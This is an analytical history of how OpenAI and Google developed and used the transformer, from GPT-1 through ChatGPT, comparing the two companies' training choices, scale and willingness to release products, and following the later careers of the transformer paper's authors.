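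Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, had expected something of the kind. He explained why in a conversation with Jensen Huang (*Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023)). Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem. If a model gives the next character a probability p, a compression program can store that character in about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. To compress reviews very well, a model has to use every regularity in them, including whether the customer is pleased. Sutskever said the hard part at the time was realising that next-token prediction was worth doing.

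OpenAI thought the effect was probably a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. But the results were weaker on long documents, and the team suspected that the network had trouble retaining information over hundreds or thousands of characters. Ten weeks later, Vaswani and colleagues published a design in which every position in a text can draw directly on every other. Most readers saw it as a better translation system, but it might also solve OpenAI's problem with long documents.

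### Taking up the transformer

Sutskever was well placed to notice the paper because he had co-written the 2014 LSTM translation system and knew the transformer team from his time at Google Brain. In the conversation with Huang, he recalled that when the transformer came out, "we immediately went, oh my God, this is the thing". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, gave Levy a similar account of Sutskever's reaction. Radford told Levy that he made more progress in two weeks with the transformer than in the previous two years.

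They all said this in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the choice look wise. Some emails from 2017, public because OpenAI and its co-founder Elon Musk later went to court, complicate that account. OpenAI (2024) published several in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. On 12 June 2017, the day the transformer paper appeared, Sutskever sent Musk an update about the video game Dota 2, robotics, and self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with each other.

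That email was probably too early to mention the paper. Sutskever could have mentioned the transformer in his next long email, on 12 July, but did not. He praised recent work at Google on designing networks automatically and at Facebook on training with 256 GPUs. He wrote that several key ideas for building AGI (artificial general intelligence) were still missing, and he expected to find the right algorithm by experimenting with competing agents in a simulation. He did predict convincing chatbots within three years.

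A month after the paper came out, the transformer was evidently not yet OpenAI's strategy. Sutskever could have been thrilled by it and already had Radford working on it. These emails might not show that, because OpenAI redacted parts of them and an update for a major donor would naturally focus on the flagship projects.

The trial exhibits support the same conclusion. The 2017 and 2018 exhibits that The Verge describes in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) are mostly about money, control of the company and fear of Google's laboratory DeepMind. In its tax return for 2017, OpenAI singled out its Dota result. In December 2018, six months after the first GPT, Musk told Sam Altman, who would soon become chief executive, that without a dramatic change OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%." Musk had left the board by then, but he still received updates every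 few weeks.

The emails do support one claim in the later accounts, that OpenAI believed in scale before it had a transformer. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In July he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He was thinking mainly of games and robots. He told Huang that the question was what to use the scale for.

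### GPT-1

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the model now called GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It was a decoder-only transformer, a design they credited to the Google team that had trained one five months earlier to write Wikipedia articles. It had 12 layers and 117 million parameters, about half the parameter count of the big translation transformer.

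Training had two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict each token from those before it, as the Wikipedia-writing model had, with a context of 512 tokens. The text came from more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels. Radford and colleagues wanted long continuous passages so that the model could learn connections across many sentences. They rejected a data set of similar size because its sentences were in random order.

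OpenAI trained GPT-1 on 100 passes through the books, which contained about a billion words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total comes to around 7 × 10^19 FLOPs. That is three times the estimate for the big translation transformer but half of what Google used to train the French version of GNMT in 2016, so Google easily had enough computing power to train GPT-1.

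The second stage was fine-tuning, a short round of training on labelled examples of one task. It added only one layer to the network, as BERT's fine-tuning did a few months later. Radford and colleagues kept the rest of the design and rewrote each task as a single piece of text. They joined two sentences with a separator to test whether one followed from the other. For a multiple-choice question, they ran the model once with each answer and compared the scores.

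The table gives the results on all 12 tasks. For eight of them, Radford and colleagues also tried an LSTM in place of the transformer, and a transformer without pretraining. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100, but the tasks use different measures.

| Task | Best earlier score | GPT-1 | LSTM instead | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the end of a story | 77.6 | 86.5 | not tested | not tested |
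| School exam questions | 53.3 | 59.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Inference, science | 83.3 | 88.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Inference, picture captions | 89.3 | 89.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Inference, mixed sources | 80.4 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Inference, Wikipedia | 82.3 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 71.2 |
| Inference, small news set | 61.7 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
| Similarity of sentences | 81.0 | 82.0 | 71.8 | 30.9 |
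| Duplicate questions | 66.1 | 70.3 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| Paraphrases | 86.0 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 79.4 |
| Sentiment | 93.2 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Grammatical or not | 35.0 | 45.4 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
| Average of the last eight | not given | 74.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 |

GPT-1 set records on nine of the 12 tasks, often beating systems designed for just one of them. It did not set a record on sentiment analysis, where a recurrent network that Radford had helped build still had the best score.

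Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points, and the LSTM scored higher only on paraphrases. Leaving out pretraining lowered the average by 14.8 points, so pretraining mattered more overall. On the inference task with mixed sources, however, the transformer without pretraining scored higher than the LSTM with it.

This was early direct evidence that the transformer's advantage extended beyond translation, and it appeared only three months after Tran and colleagues had found small transformers slightly worse than LSTMs at predicting text. But the comparison favored the transformer. The LSTM had one layer of 2,048 units, half the width of the one OpenAI had used for the sentiment neuron. Excluding the vectors for individual tokens, that layer has perhaps 23 to 34 million parameters, against 85 million in GPT-1's 12 layers, so some of the 5.6 points could be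 due to size. A larger LSTM would have been slow to train, which was a practical argument for the transformer, but the paper doesn't compare training times.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which looks more important now, Radford and colleagues tested the pretrained model on some tasks without any fine-tuning. To judge sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. These improvised methods worked better the longer the model had been pretrained. The team suspected that the model was learning to do many tasks because doing them helped it predict text.

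A careful reader in June 2018 could have taken that as a hint that a much larger model might not need fine-tuning, though Radford and colleagues did not claim this. They hoped to encourage research on learning from unlabelled text, and did not say how much better a bigger model would be. Four months later BERT beat GPT-1 on most of the same tasks, so OpenAI's approach looked second best on the usual tests.

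### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI responded by making the same kind of model bigger. Radford had concluded that getting the most out of the transformer required training it on enormous amounts of data, an idea his colleague Rewon Child called "Big Transformer". Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's board, told Levy that this meant running the laboratory more like an engineering organisation, with researchers less free to train their own models and write elegant papers.

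GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, 13 times as many as GPT-1. OpenAI trained it on web pages instead of novels, and it could take in 1,024 tokens at once, up from 512, according to lecture slides on *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. OpenAI now tested the model mainly without fine-tuning, which had been a side experiment in 2018.

OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of GPT-2. Radford worried about spam, and Mira Murati, later the company's chief technology officer, recalled that the team thought an open release "could be really dangerous". OpenAI then published larger versions, ending with the full model in November 2019, and no disaster followed. GPT-2 got far more attention than GPT-1 had because of headlines about an AI too dangerous to release.

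For the next step, OpenAI needed more money than a non-profit could raise. In March 2019 it set up a company whose investors could earn a limited profit, and Microsoft then invested a billion dollars in computing time. The investment funded GPT-3, published in mid-2020, a few months after OpenAI's researchers measured how language models improve with scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training took 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, over 4,000 times as much as GPT-1 and about 14,000 times as much as the big translation transformer.

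GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, without a new training set or any change to its parameters. For instance, a user could type a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and GPT-3 would usually continue with the French for it. Given different examples, it could answer questions or write simple programs. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" had described plans to apply the transformer to more tasks, each with its own training data, whereas a GPT-3 user could specify a new task in a few lines of text.

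OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 over the internet, and in September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model itself. OpenAI kept the parameters secret, so GPT-3 was less open than BERT or T5, but many more people without machine learning skills could try it.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, descended from GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Sutskever traced this method partly to OpenAI's work on Dota, so the projects that dominated the 2017 emails contributed something to ChatGPT.

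OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022 and that everyone at OpenAI was impressed by it and saw only flaws in GPT-3.5. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT. Brockman saw the launch mainly as a chance to get the serving infrastructure working before GPT-4. Altman told Levy that another reason for the launch was to get the public used to chatting with a weaker model first.

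ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users within months. Radford admitted he had underestimated how much an easy conversational interface would matter. The people who had recognised the transformer's potential early were still surprised by its most famous product, which ran on a model they considered out of date.

### Google and OpenAI side by side

The table shows the largest well-known transformer that each company had announced by each date. It leaves out Google's GShard and Switch Transformer, whose parameter counts aren't comparable with the others. The compute figures are rough. Most assume six operations per parameter per token, but T5's assumes three because each token passes through only half of the network. The figure for Google's 2017 model comes from the paper itself, and LaMDA's is based on its training time on Google's chips.

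| Date | Company | Model and parameters | Trained to | FLOPs | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Google | Big transformer, 213 million | translate | 2 × 10^19 | open code |
| | OpenAI | none | | | |
| End of 2018 | Google | BERT, 340 million | fill in missing words | 1–3 × 10^20 | free download |
| | OpenAI | GPT-1, 117 million | predict the next token | 7 × 10^19 | free download |
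| End of 2019 | Google | T5, 11 billion | fill in missing passages, then do labelled tasks | 3 × 10^22 | free download |
| | OpenAI | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | predict the next token | not published | free download, after a nine-month delay |
| End of 2020 | Google | T5, 11 billion | as above | 3 × 10^22 | free download |
| | OpenAI | GPT-3, 175 billion | predict the next token | 3 × 10^23 | online, for approved users |
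| End of 2021 | Google | LaMDA, 137 billion | predict the next token | 4 × 10^23 | none |
| | OpenAI | GPT-3, 175 billion | predict the next token | 3 × 10^23 | online, paid |
| November 2022 | Google | PaLM, 540 billion | predict the next token | 2.5 × 10^24 | none |
| | OpenAI | GPT-3.5, size not published | predict the next token, then please human raters | not published | free to anyone through ChatGPT |

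OpenAI was clearly ahead for only part of this period. Google had the larger model in 2018 and 2019, and by April 2022 it had trained a model with about eight times the compute used for GPT-3. OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022, though its size and training compute are not public.

### Why the records differ

The choice of training task best explains the gap in 2020. OpenAI trained every model in the table to predict the next token, while Google trained its main models before LaMDA to translate or fill in missing text. A next-token model can attempt any task that someone can write as the beginning of a text, which made GPT-3 so flexible. BERT could not do this, though it had done better than GPT-1 on the tests of 2018.

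Google built a next-token model that wrote Wikipedia articles before GPT-1 came out, but it was trained to summarise sources. Google's chatbot Meena, also a next-token model, came before GPT-3 but was much smaller and learned only from online conversations. The company had everything it needed to train a model on general text at GPT-3's scale, but didn't do so until later.

The table only partly supports the common view that OpenAI succeeded because of its faith in scale. Google was interested in scale too, and built T5 and GShard, the latter published within weeks of GPT-3. OpenAI's bet was much larger relative to its resources, since by its own count it had 600 GPUs in 2017. It also put the compute into one general model, so its bet on scale is hard to separate from its choice of task. In an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever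 dated the start of the age of scaling to 2020, plus or minus a few years.

Tolerance of product risk best explains why the public was talking to OpenAI's model and not Google's by 2022. Task and scale don't explain it, because Google's PaLM was an enormous model that predicted the next token, and its LaMDA was already a chatbot. The only difference left in the table is access. ChatGPT invented facts, as LaMDA did, and OpenAI released it anyway.

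OpenAI wasn't always the bolder company, though. It held back GPT-2 for nine months in the same year that Google released T5 for anyone to download. It also waited about six months after finishing GPT-4 to launch it. Its executives argued about whether to release ChatGPT, and since they expected a modest reception, they may not have seen the release as very risky.

Size probably mattered too, but comparing one small company with one huge one can't show how much. Being small made it easier for OpenAI to put most of its effort behind one idea, but also left it dependent on Microsoft for computing power. D'Angelo claimed that nobody else did the tedious engineering needed to scale up the transformer, but he sat on OpenAI's board, and Google's models show that its engineers could do it too. OpenAI's clearest advantage was that, unlike Google, it had no search business to protect.

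## What authors and executives said afterwards

Most of the well-known statements about whether Google understood the transformer date from 2023 or later, when ChatGPT had made the question embarrassing for Google and flattering for OpenAI. They are weaker evidence than anything written in 2017 or 2018, because people who know the outcome can easily remember an old hunch as a prediction, and nearly everyone who spoke had a company to promote or a decision to defend. A statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest or if a document from the time supports it.

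| Speaker | Date | Position when speaking | Position in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | March 2023 and March 2024 | start-up founder | researcher at Google Brain |
| Sam Altman | 2023 | chief executive of OpenAI | co-chair of OpenAI |
| Aidan Gomez | July 2023 | chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses | intern at Google Brain |
| Illia Polosukhin | July 2023 | co-founder of the blockchain company NEAR | Google researcher until he left that year |
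| Llion Jones | July 2023 | about to leave Google for his own start-up | Google researcher |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | March 2024 | chief executive of Inceptive, a biotechnology company | Google researcher |
| Łukasz Kaiser | March 2024 | researcher at OpenAI | researcher at Google Brain |
| Noam Shazeer | February 2025 | a leader of Gemini, Google's family of AI models | researcher at Google Brain |
| Jeff Dean | February 2025 | Google's chief scientist | head of Google Brain |
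| Sergey Brin | December 2025 | board member of Alphabet, Google's parent company, working on Gemini | president of Alphabet |
| Sundar Pichai | 2023 and April 2026 | chief executive of Google and Alphabet | chief executive of Google |

Steven Levy gathered many of these statements for his history of the paper in Wired in March 2024. Madhumita Murgia had published a similar history in the Financial Times in July 2023. The speakers disagree about whether Google failed to understand the Transformer's importance, understood it but failed to act, or had good reason to wait.

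### Did Google understand it?

Altman told Levy in 2023 that when the paper came out, "I don't think anyone at Google realized what it meant." Altman ran OpenAI, Google's main competitor, and could not have known what everyone at Google thought. OpenAI was also slower to recognize the paper's importance than he implied, since a month after it came out Sutskever was still writing to Musk about video games and robots.

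Levy asked several of the paper's authors whether their bosses had ever called them in for updates, and they more or less said no. According to Levy, senior managers saw the transformer as one more interesting AI project. The authors would know whether anyone had asked, but the lack of meetings is better evidence that managers felt no urgency than that they didn't understand the transformer.

In a talk at Stanford in December 2025, Brin said that Google "for sure messed up" (transcript, Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He said the company "didn't take it all that seriously" when it published the paper, didn't invest enough in computing power to scale the design up, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to pursue the idea a "super smart insight".

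Brin's admission is stronger evidence than a competitor's jibe because he co-founded Google, although the company was doing well with Gemini by then and he risked little by making it. He is a weaker witness for the years he was away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that Brin had retired from Google in 2019, so he was absent when the company first decided to keep its chatbots private. Even before he retired, he seems to have had little involvement in the research. He recalled telling Dean, whose neural network group started out in Brin's division, "you do whatever you want".

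Brin's claim about computing power is right relative to Google's resources. Google did scale up quickly in absolute terms, since training T5 in 2019 took over a thousand times as much compute as the big translation transformer. But GPT-3 took about ten times as much as T5, and OpenAI was a far smaller company than Google.

On 26 December 2018, less than three months after BERT came out, the Google search engineer Eric Lehman predicted in an email exchange with two colleagues that a deep learning system would soon clearly outperform the relevance algorithms Google had built up over 20 years. He thought this was nearly certain to happen within five years and could happen within six months. By relevance he meant judging whether a web page and a query are about the same thing, which he considered the main task in ranking. The emails (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2023) became public as an exhibit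 in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

Lehman was reacting to BERT's effect on a neighbouring team that worked on direct answers to questions. BERT had just "abruptly subsumed essentially all preceding work" there, which was "a complete shock" to the team. A colleague who apparently led that team strongly agreed with Lehman, thought six months was much closer to the truth than five years, and said that many people were reacting with fear.

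Lehman also saw the danger to the business. Deep learning had wiped out Google's earlier advantages in translation, and a small start-up, probably DeepL, had beaten its new translator on benchmarks. He thought the same could happen in search, because BERT suggested that learning from raw text could largely replace the huge amounts of user feedback Google had collected. Microsoft, Baidu, Amazon or even a start-up might build such a system first.

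Altman's claim is therefore clearly wrong by the end of 2018. Four years before ChatGPT, some of Google's own search engineers understood and wrote that a transformer trained on plain text could threaten the company's main product. But the shock also counts against Google, because the transformer had been public for 18 months, its inventors worked for the same company, and the people whose work it would overturn had not expected it. Lehman was also thinking about ranking web pages, and did not mention a system that would write the answers.

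### What the authors expected

Vaswani told Levy that one night, while the team was working on the paper, he said to Gomez that the design would go beyond translation. He had a hunch that speech, audio and vision would all need a single architecture, as in the human brain. He had given a similar account earlier in USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023), saying he was "seeking a universal model" when he began the work in 2016.

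This could easily be hindsight, but the paper's plans for images, audio and video, the MultiModel paper four days later and the August post from Google Research (2017) all support his account. Uszkoreit also remembers that the authors obsessed over the passage on future work because they knew the result might be a big deal.

Vaswani's remarks are good evidence that he expected one design to work for many kinds of data. They don't show that he expected ChatGPT, a large model that learned many tasks by reading text, and the USC article says ChatGPT wasn't necessarily his goal.

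Other people remember a more modest aim, though both versions can be true, since the eight authors may have had different aims. Seven of the authors appeared on stage with Nvidia's chief executive in 2024, and Nvidia reported that the team had first set out to overcome the limits of recurrent networks. Pichai has also said that the team was thinking about how to improve translation.

Kaiser told Levy that around the time of publication, Shazeer proposed to Google executives that the company abandon its entire search index and train a huge transformer instead. Google searches this index, a stored catalogue of web pages, to answer queries. Without it, the network would have to answer from what it had learned in training. Kaiser recalled that even he had thought the idea ridiculous.

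This account rests only on Kaiser's memory after almost seven years, but it is fairly credible. It reflects badly on him, and since he worked at OpenAI by 2024, he had little reason to exaggerate how far-sighted people at Google had been.

Kaiser's reaction was also reasonable in 2017. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shazeer estimated that a model can memorise roughly one fact per parameter. By that estimate, the largest transformer in the 2017 paper could have held about 213 million facts, far fewer than the web contains, and it would have needed constant retraining to keep up with the news. Dean added in the same interview that training mixes trillions of words together, so a model sometimes gets a date wrong, whereas text placed directly in its input stays "really sharp and clear". That is a good argument for keeping an index and letting the model read from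 it.

Shazeer was right about the direction, but his plan came far too early. Lehman's email, written 18 months later, describes a milder version of the same idea. Lehman thought the old methods would eventually crumble, but opposed going "all in" because Google might give up significant gains from traditional methods while it waited.

Shazeer also told Patel that when he saw early neural language models, predicting the next word struck him as "the best problem in the world". He said it was simple to state, the web supplied virtually unlimited training data, and a system that did it very well could do almost anything. Sutskever held a similar view at OpenAI. Shazeer's interest is also evident in his 2016 paper on language modelling.

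Shazeer had the grandest plans for the transformer of any of the paper's authors, but he doesn't seem to have foreseen everything that followed. In *AI Transformed*, an interview with the education company DeepLearning.AI, he described the transformer as a better tool for language and said he was surprised by how well BERT's pretraining transferred to other tasks in 2018. His surprise makes it hard to blame executives for not predicting this in 2017.

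### The doubters

Some of the people closest to the project doubted that it would work. Hans Uszkoreit, Jakob's father and a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical about giving up recurrent networks. Jakob told Levy that the two of them disagreed about it at the dinner table.

Colleagues at Google reacted in much the same way, according to a July 2023 Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives. Jakob Uszkoreit went around the office drawing the design on whiteboards, and colleagues were often incredulous. Jones said that removing recurrence "sounded mad". According to the column, Google's researchers generally saw no need to replace methods that already worked.

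Inventors tend to enjoy stories about people who doubted them, so these accounts may be exaggerated. But the doubts were sensible, since Google had just put a recurrent system, GNMT, into Google Translate with great success. The sceptics were also asking whether the transformer would work rather than how much it would matter, and the translation scores settled that question within months.

Jones said he was convinced when he watched the model work out whether "it" meant the animal or the street in a pair of sentences like the ones in Uszkoreit's August 2017 post. He remembered thinking, "This is special." The post shows that the result was real, but nobody recorded his reaction at the time.

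### Understood, but did not act

Uszkoreit rejected Altman's version when he spoke to Levy, saying it was evident to the team that transformers could do "really magical things". He said Google could realistically have had GPT-3, or even GPT-3.5, in 2019 or perhaps 2020, and that the hard question was why it had done nothing with what it had seen.

The GPT-3 part of Uszkoreit's claim is plausible. Google already had a decoder that wrote long texts, and it could have closed the gap in compute between T5 and GPT-3 by training on more chips for longer. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, so Uszkoreit is claiming that Google could have built a comparable model at the same time or up to a year or so earlier.

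Uszkoreit's claim about GPT-3.5 is much harder to believe. The version behind ChatGPT depended on further training with human ratings, and OpenAI took more than two years after GPT-3 to produce it. Uszkoreit no longer worked for Google and had no need to defend the company, but the claim reflects well on the people who designed the transformer.

Gomez told Murgia that Google wasn't modernising and wasn't adopting the technology. That is too sweeping, since Google was using BERT in Search by October 2019 and a transformer encoder in Translate by June 2020. Gomez's company also competed with Google for business customers. The Bloomberg column is less accurate still. It claims that the transformer spent years in "relative hibernation" and that Google took a long time to apply it to BERT, which was a transformer from the start.

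The complaint is fair if it is limited to chatbots, and the former employees in the column offer some explanations. Polosukhin said that Google "doesn't move" unless an idea is a billion-dollar business. Others described layers of management that had to approve ideas, and a lack of clear direction at Google Brain. According to the column, Google had 7,133 AI staff in 2023, compared with about 150 AI researchers at OpenAI.

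Polosukhin left in 2017, so he can't have seen the later arguments about releasing chatbots, but his explanation fits the record. All those managers didn't stop BERT from reaching Search within a year, because a better search engine was obviously worth billions, whereas nobody could say in 2020 what a chatbot would be worth. Google was probably slow mainly with new kinds of product.

Fast Company reported that Shazeer criticised Google for being too cautious when he left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. When he came back in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, he praised Google's "excellent, good-hearted leaders". He may have meant both statements, but each suited the job he was starting.

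In 2025, Patel asked Shazeer whether Google would still publish the transformer paper if it had the choice again. Shazeer said it was good that the transformer had spread, and that Google "probably" did "need to see the size of the opportunity", which often shows in what other companies are doing. Shazeer, who was working for Google at the time, was partly conceding Altman's point. Many people at Google knew that the transformer was powerful, but the company didn't know how large a business it could become until OpenAI showed it.

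### Was it reasonable to wait?

Pichai has defended the delay several times. He told Levy in 2023 that it wasn't clear things would have worked out as well if Google had gone first, since it could do more once people had seen how such a system worked. Nobody can test that claim, and it can't have been Google's reason at the time, because Google didn't know that anyone else was about to launch a successful product.

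Sundar Pichai said in Cheeky Pint's *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai* (2026) that Google used the transformer in Search "immediately", and that BERT and a later model called MUM brought some of the biggest jumps in search quality of that period. He said Google had also conceived of a product like ChatGPT, in the form of LaMDA, but the version he saw was too toxic to release and had not been through full training with human feedback. He added that Google's experience with search gave it a higher standard for quality.

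"Immediately" is an exaggeration, since Google started using BERT in Search more than two years after the transformer paper. The comparison of LaMDA with ChatGPT is fair, and so is the point about toxicity, given the LaMDA team's own safety results. The lack of training with human feedback is a weaker excuse. Researchers at OpenAI and Alphabet's DeepMind had published an early version of that method together in 2017, so Google could have put more work into it sooner.

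Google's executives were already cautious before ChatGPT embarrassed them. Four weeks before its launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave the Associated Press an interview that Fortune (2023) later carried. Asked about letting people produce text and images in bulk without controls, he said "no, not at this stage", and that Google would not be acting responsibly if it drove that. This is the best evidence for Pichai's defence, because Ghahramani didn't yet know how holding back would affect Google.

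Pichai also conceded on Cheeky Pint that Google may have missed a signal. He suggested that each new GPT model perhaps improved more at writing code than at ordinary language, and that OpenAI could see this through its work with GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. If he is right, OpenAI had better evidence than Google about the value of larger models, as well as more willingness to take risks. This could explain Google's hesitation only in the last couple of years before ChatGPT.

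In his interview with Patel, Dean gave the most convincing explanation. He said Google judged chatbots by the standards of a search engine, which should ideally always be right, and these models often weren't. Many employees had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, but Google "didn't quite appreciate" how useful a chatbot could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising text. Asked why competitors had been ahead, he said that Google might have liked to release its chatbot earlier, but that taking its time was "not a bad path".

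He admits a specific mistake, and his account fits what Google published before ChatGPT. The headline scores for Meena and LaMDA did not measure whether the chatbots could help someone finish a piece of work.

It also weakens the case for waiting. A chatbot that invents facts is a serious problem if people use it in place of a search engine, but less of one if they use it to shorten their own text or write a first draft of a letter. Google could have released a writing assistant well before November 2022, with a warning that it might get facts wrong. Google would still have had to deal with the offensive replies that Dean also mentioned.

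## Where the eight authors went

All eight of the transformer paper's authors had left Google by the end of 2023, and the company's critics tend to see their departures as a judgment on how it treated their work. According to a July 2023 Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, they "didn't see a long-term future at Google". But most of them stayed for about four years after the paper came out, which fits poorly with that claim.

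| Author | Left Google | Reason | Went to | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017, before publication | to start a company | NEAR.ai, later the blockchain company NEAR | co-founder of NEAR |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | to start a company | Cohere | chief executive of Cohere |
| Łukasz Kaiser | about 2021 | not known | OpenAI | researcher at OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | about 2021 | to start a company | Inceptive | chief executive of Inceptive |
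| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | to start a company | Adept, then Essential AI | Nvidia |
| Niki Parmar | about 2021 | to start a company | Adept, then Essential AI | researcher at Anthropic |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021, and again in 2026 | Google would not release his chatbot (2021); none given (2026) | Character.AI, then Google again | head of architecture research at OpenAI |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | to start a company | Sakana AI | co-founder of Sakana AI |

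Levy's history of the paper, published in Wired in March 2024, is the latest firm source for Kaiser's and Uszkoreit's positions. They have probably not moved since, because a job change by any of the eight now makes the news. For the same reason, Jones is probably still at Sakana AI, a laboratory in Tokyo.

People start companies both when they are unhappy and when investors offer them a lot of money, so wanting to start one explains little by itself. Only Shazeer's departure in 2021 is clearly linked to a particular decision by Google.

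### Start-ups and one rival

Polosukhin was the only author to leave in 2017. The paper's footnote describes his contribution as work done "while at Google Research", which suggests that he had left by the time it appeared. According to the Bloomberg column, he was already preparing to leave when the project began, which made him more willing than most to take a risk on it. His departure therefore can't have been a response to how Google treated the transformer.

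Gomez is a better example of someone who saw a use for the transformer that Google was not pursuing. He left in 2019, a year before GPT-3, to sell language models to businesses, and he later complained that Google wasn't adopting the technology. But he worked on the paper as a 20-year-old intern and was a doctoral student afterwards, so he was never settled at Google as Shazeer was. Investors valued his company, Cohere, at about $7 billion in September 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to take over the German company Aleph Alpha, in a deal that valued the two together at around $20 billion.

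Uszkoreit went into biotechnology, a less obvious choice for a researcher who was mainly frustrated that Google wouldn't launch a chatbot. Kaiser made a more obvious one and was the first of the eight to join OpenAI. He arrived roughly a year after GPT-3, when OpenAI appealed to anyone who wanted to work on large language models, whatever they thought of Google.

Vaswani and Parmar left Google for Adept, which built AI agents to operate other software, and then founded Essential AI together. The start-up raised $56.5 million in its first large funding round. AIPressRoom's *Essential AI emerges, backed by Google, Nvidia and AMD* lists Google, which bought a small share, among the investors.

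In June 2026, Nvidia took on the Essential AI team, including Vaswani. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) called this an acqui-hire, a deal in which the buyer mainly wants the staff. Goldman's *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani* added that Vaswani would work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. Goldman also reported that Nvidia wanted to take the team away from AMD, a competing chipmaker that had invested in Essential AI and made the GPUs it relied on. The claim about AMD seems to rest on an unnamed source, but the move is well supported.

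Parmar does not appear to have gone with the team. Buteau writes in *Lessons from Niki Parmar* that Parmar moved to Anthropic after Essential AI, and a profile on Lessie describes her as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who leads reinforcement learning research. Both sources are second-hand and may have copied from the same place, so this is only probable.

Jones stayed at Google longest, for six years after the paper, although the company supposedly had no future for him. When he confirmed in July 2023 that he was leaving, he told the Bloomberg columnist, "It's only recently that I've felt … famous?" ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, had made people want to know who he was.

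### Shazeer and Character.AI

Shazeer had the longest history at Google of the eight. He joined in 2000 and worked on the search engine's spelling correction, according to ITWeb. *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that he left in 2009 and came back in 2012 to work with Google Brain.

He resigned again in 2021, after Google refused to release the chatbot Meena. Huxiu reports that he had predicted, well before ChatGPT, that chatbots might replace search and create trillions of dollars in value. He and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on the same chatbots, founded Character.AI, a service where people create AI personalities and talk to them.

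Noam Shazeer wanted Google to let the public use its chatbots, which by 2021 were among the best in the world. Google had let him work on transformers throughout the four years since the paper, but their dispute over releasing the chatbots came to a head that year.

Google brought Shazeer back in August 2024 in an unusual deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* reports that Google got non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology, Shazeer and some of his researchers joined Google DeepMind, and Character.AI remained a separate company. Shazeer owned perhaps 30 to 40% of Character.AI, and press estimates put his share of the money at $750 million to $1 billion.

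Most of that price was probably for the people, since Google already had its own language models and the transformer but didn't have Shazeer. In late 2026, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. That was less than a hundredth of what Google had paid, though the comparison is rough because the two licences cover different things and AI changes a lot in two years.

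Google made Shazeer a technical leader of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He told Patel that he seemed to rejoin Google every 12 years, in 2000, 2012 and 2024. On 17 June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, noted that he had been credited as a key figure in helping Gemini catch up with ChatGPT. Google got less than two years of work from him for its $2.7 billion, though it also got several of his colleagues and kept what they built.

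Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, leads OpenAI's research on architecture, the basic design of models. 龙玥 (Long Yue), in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, relays a report by The Information that he will look for new architectures while continuing to develop the transformer.

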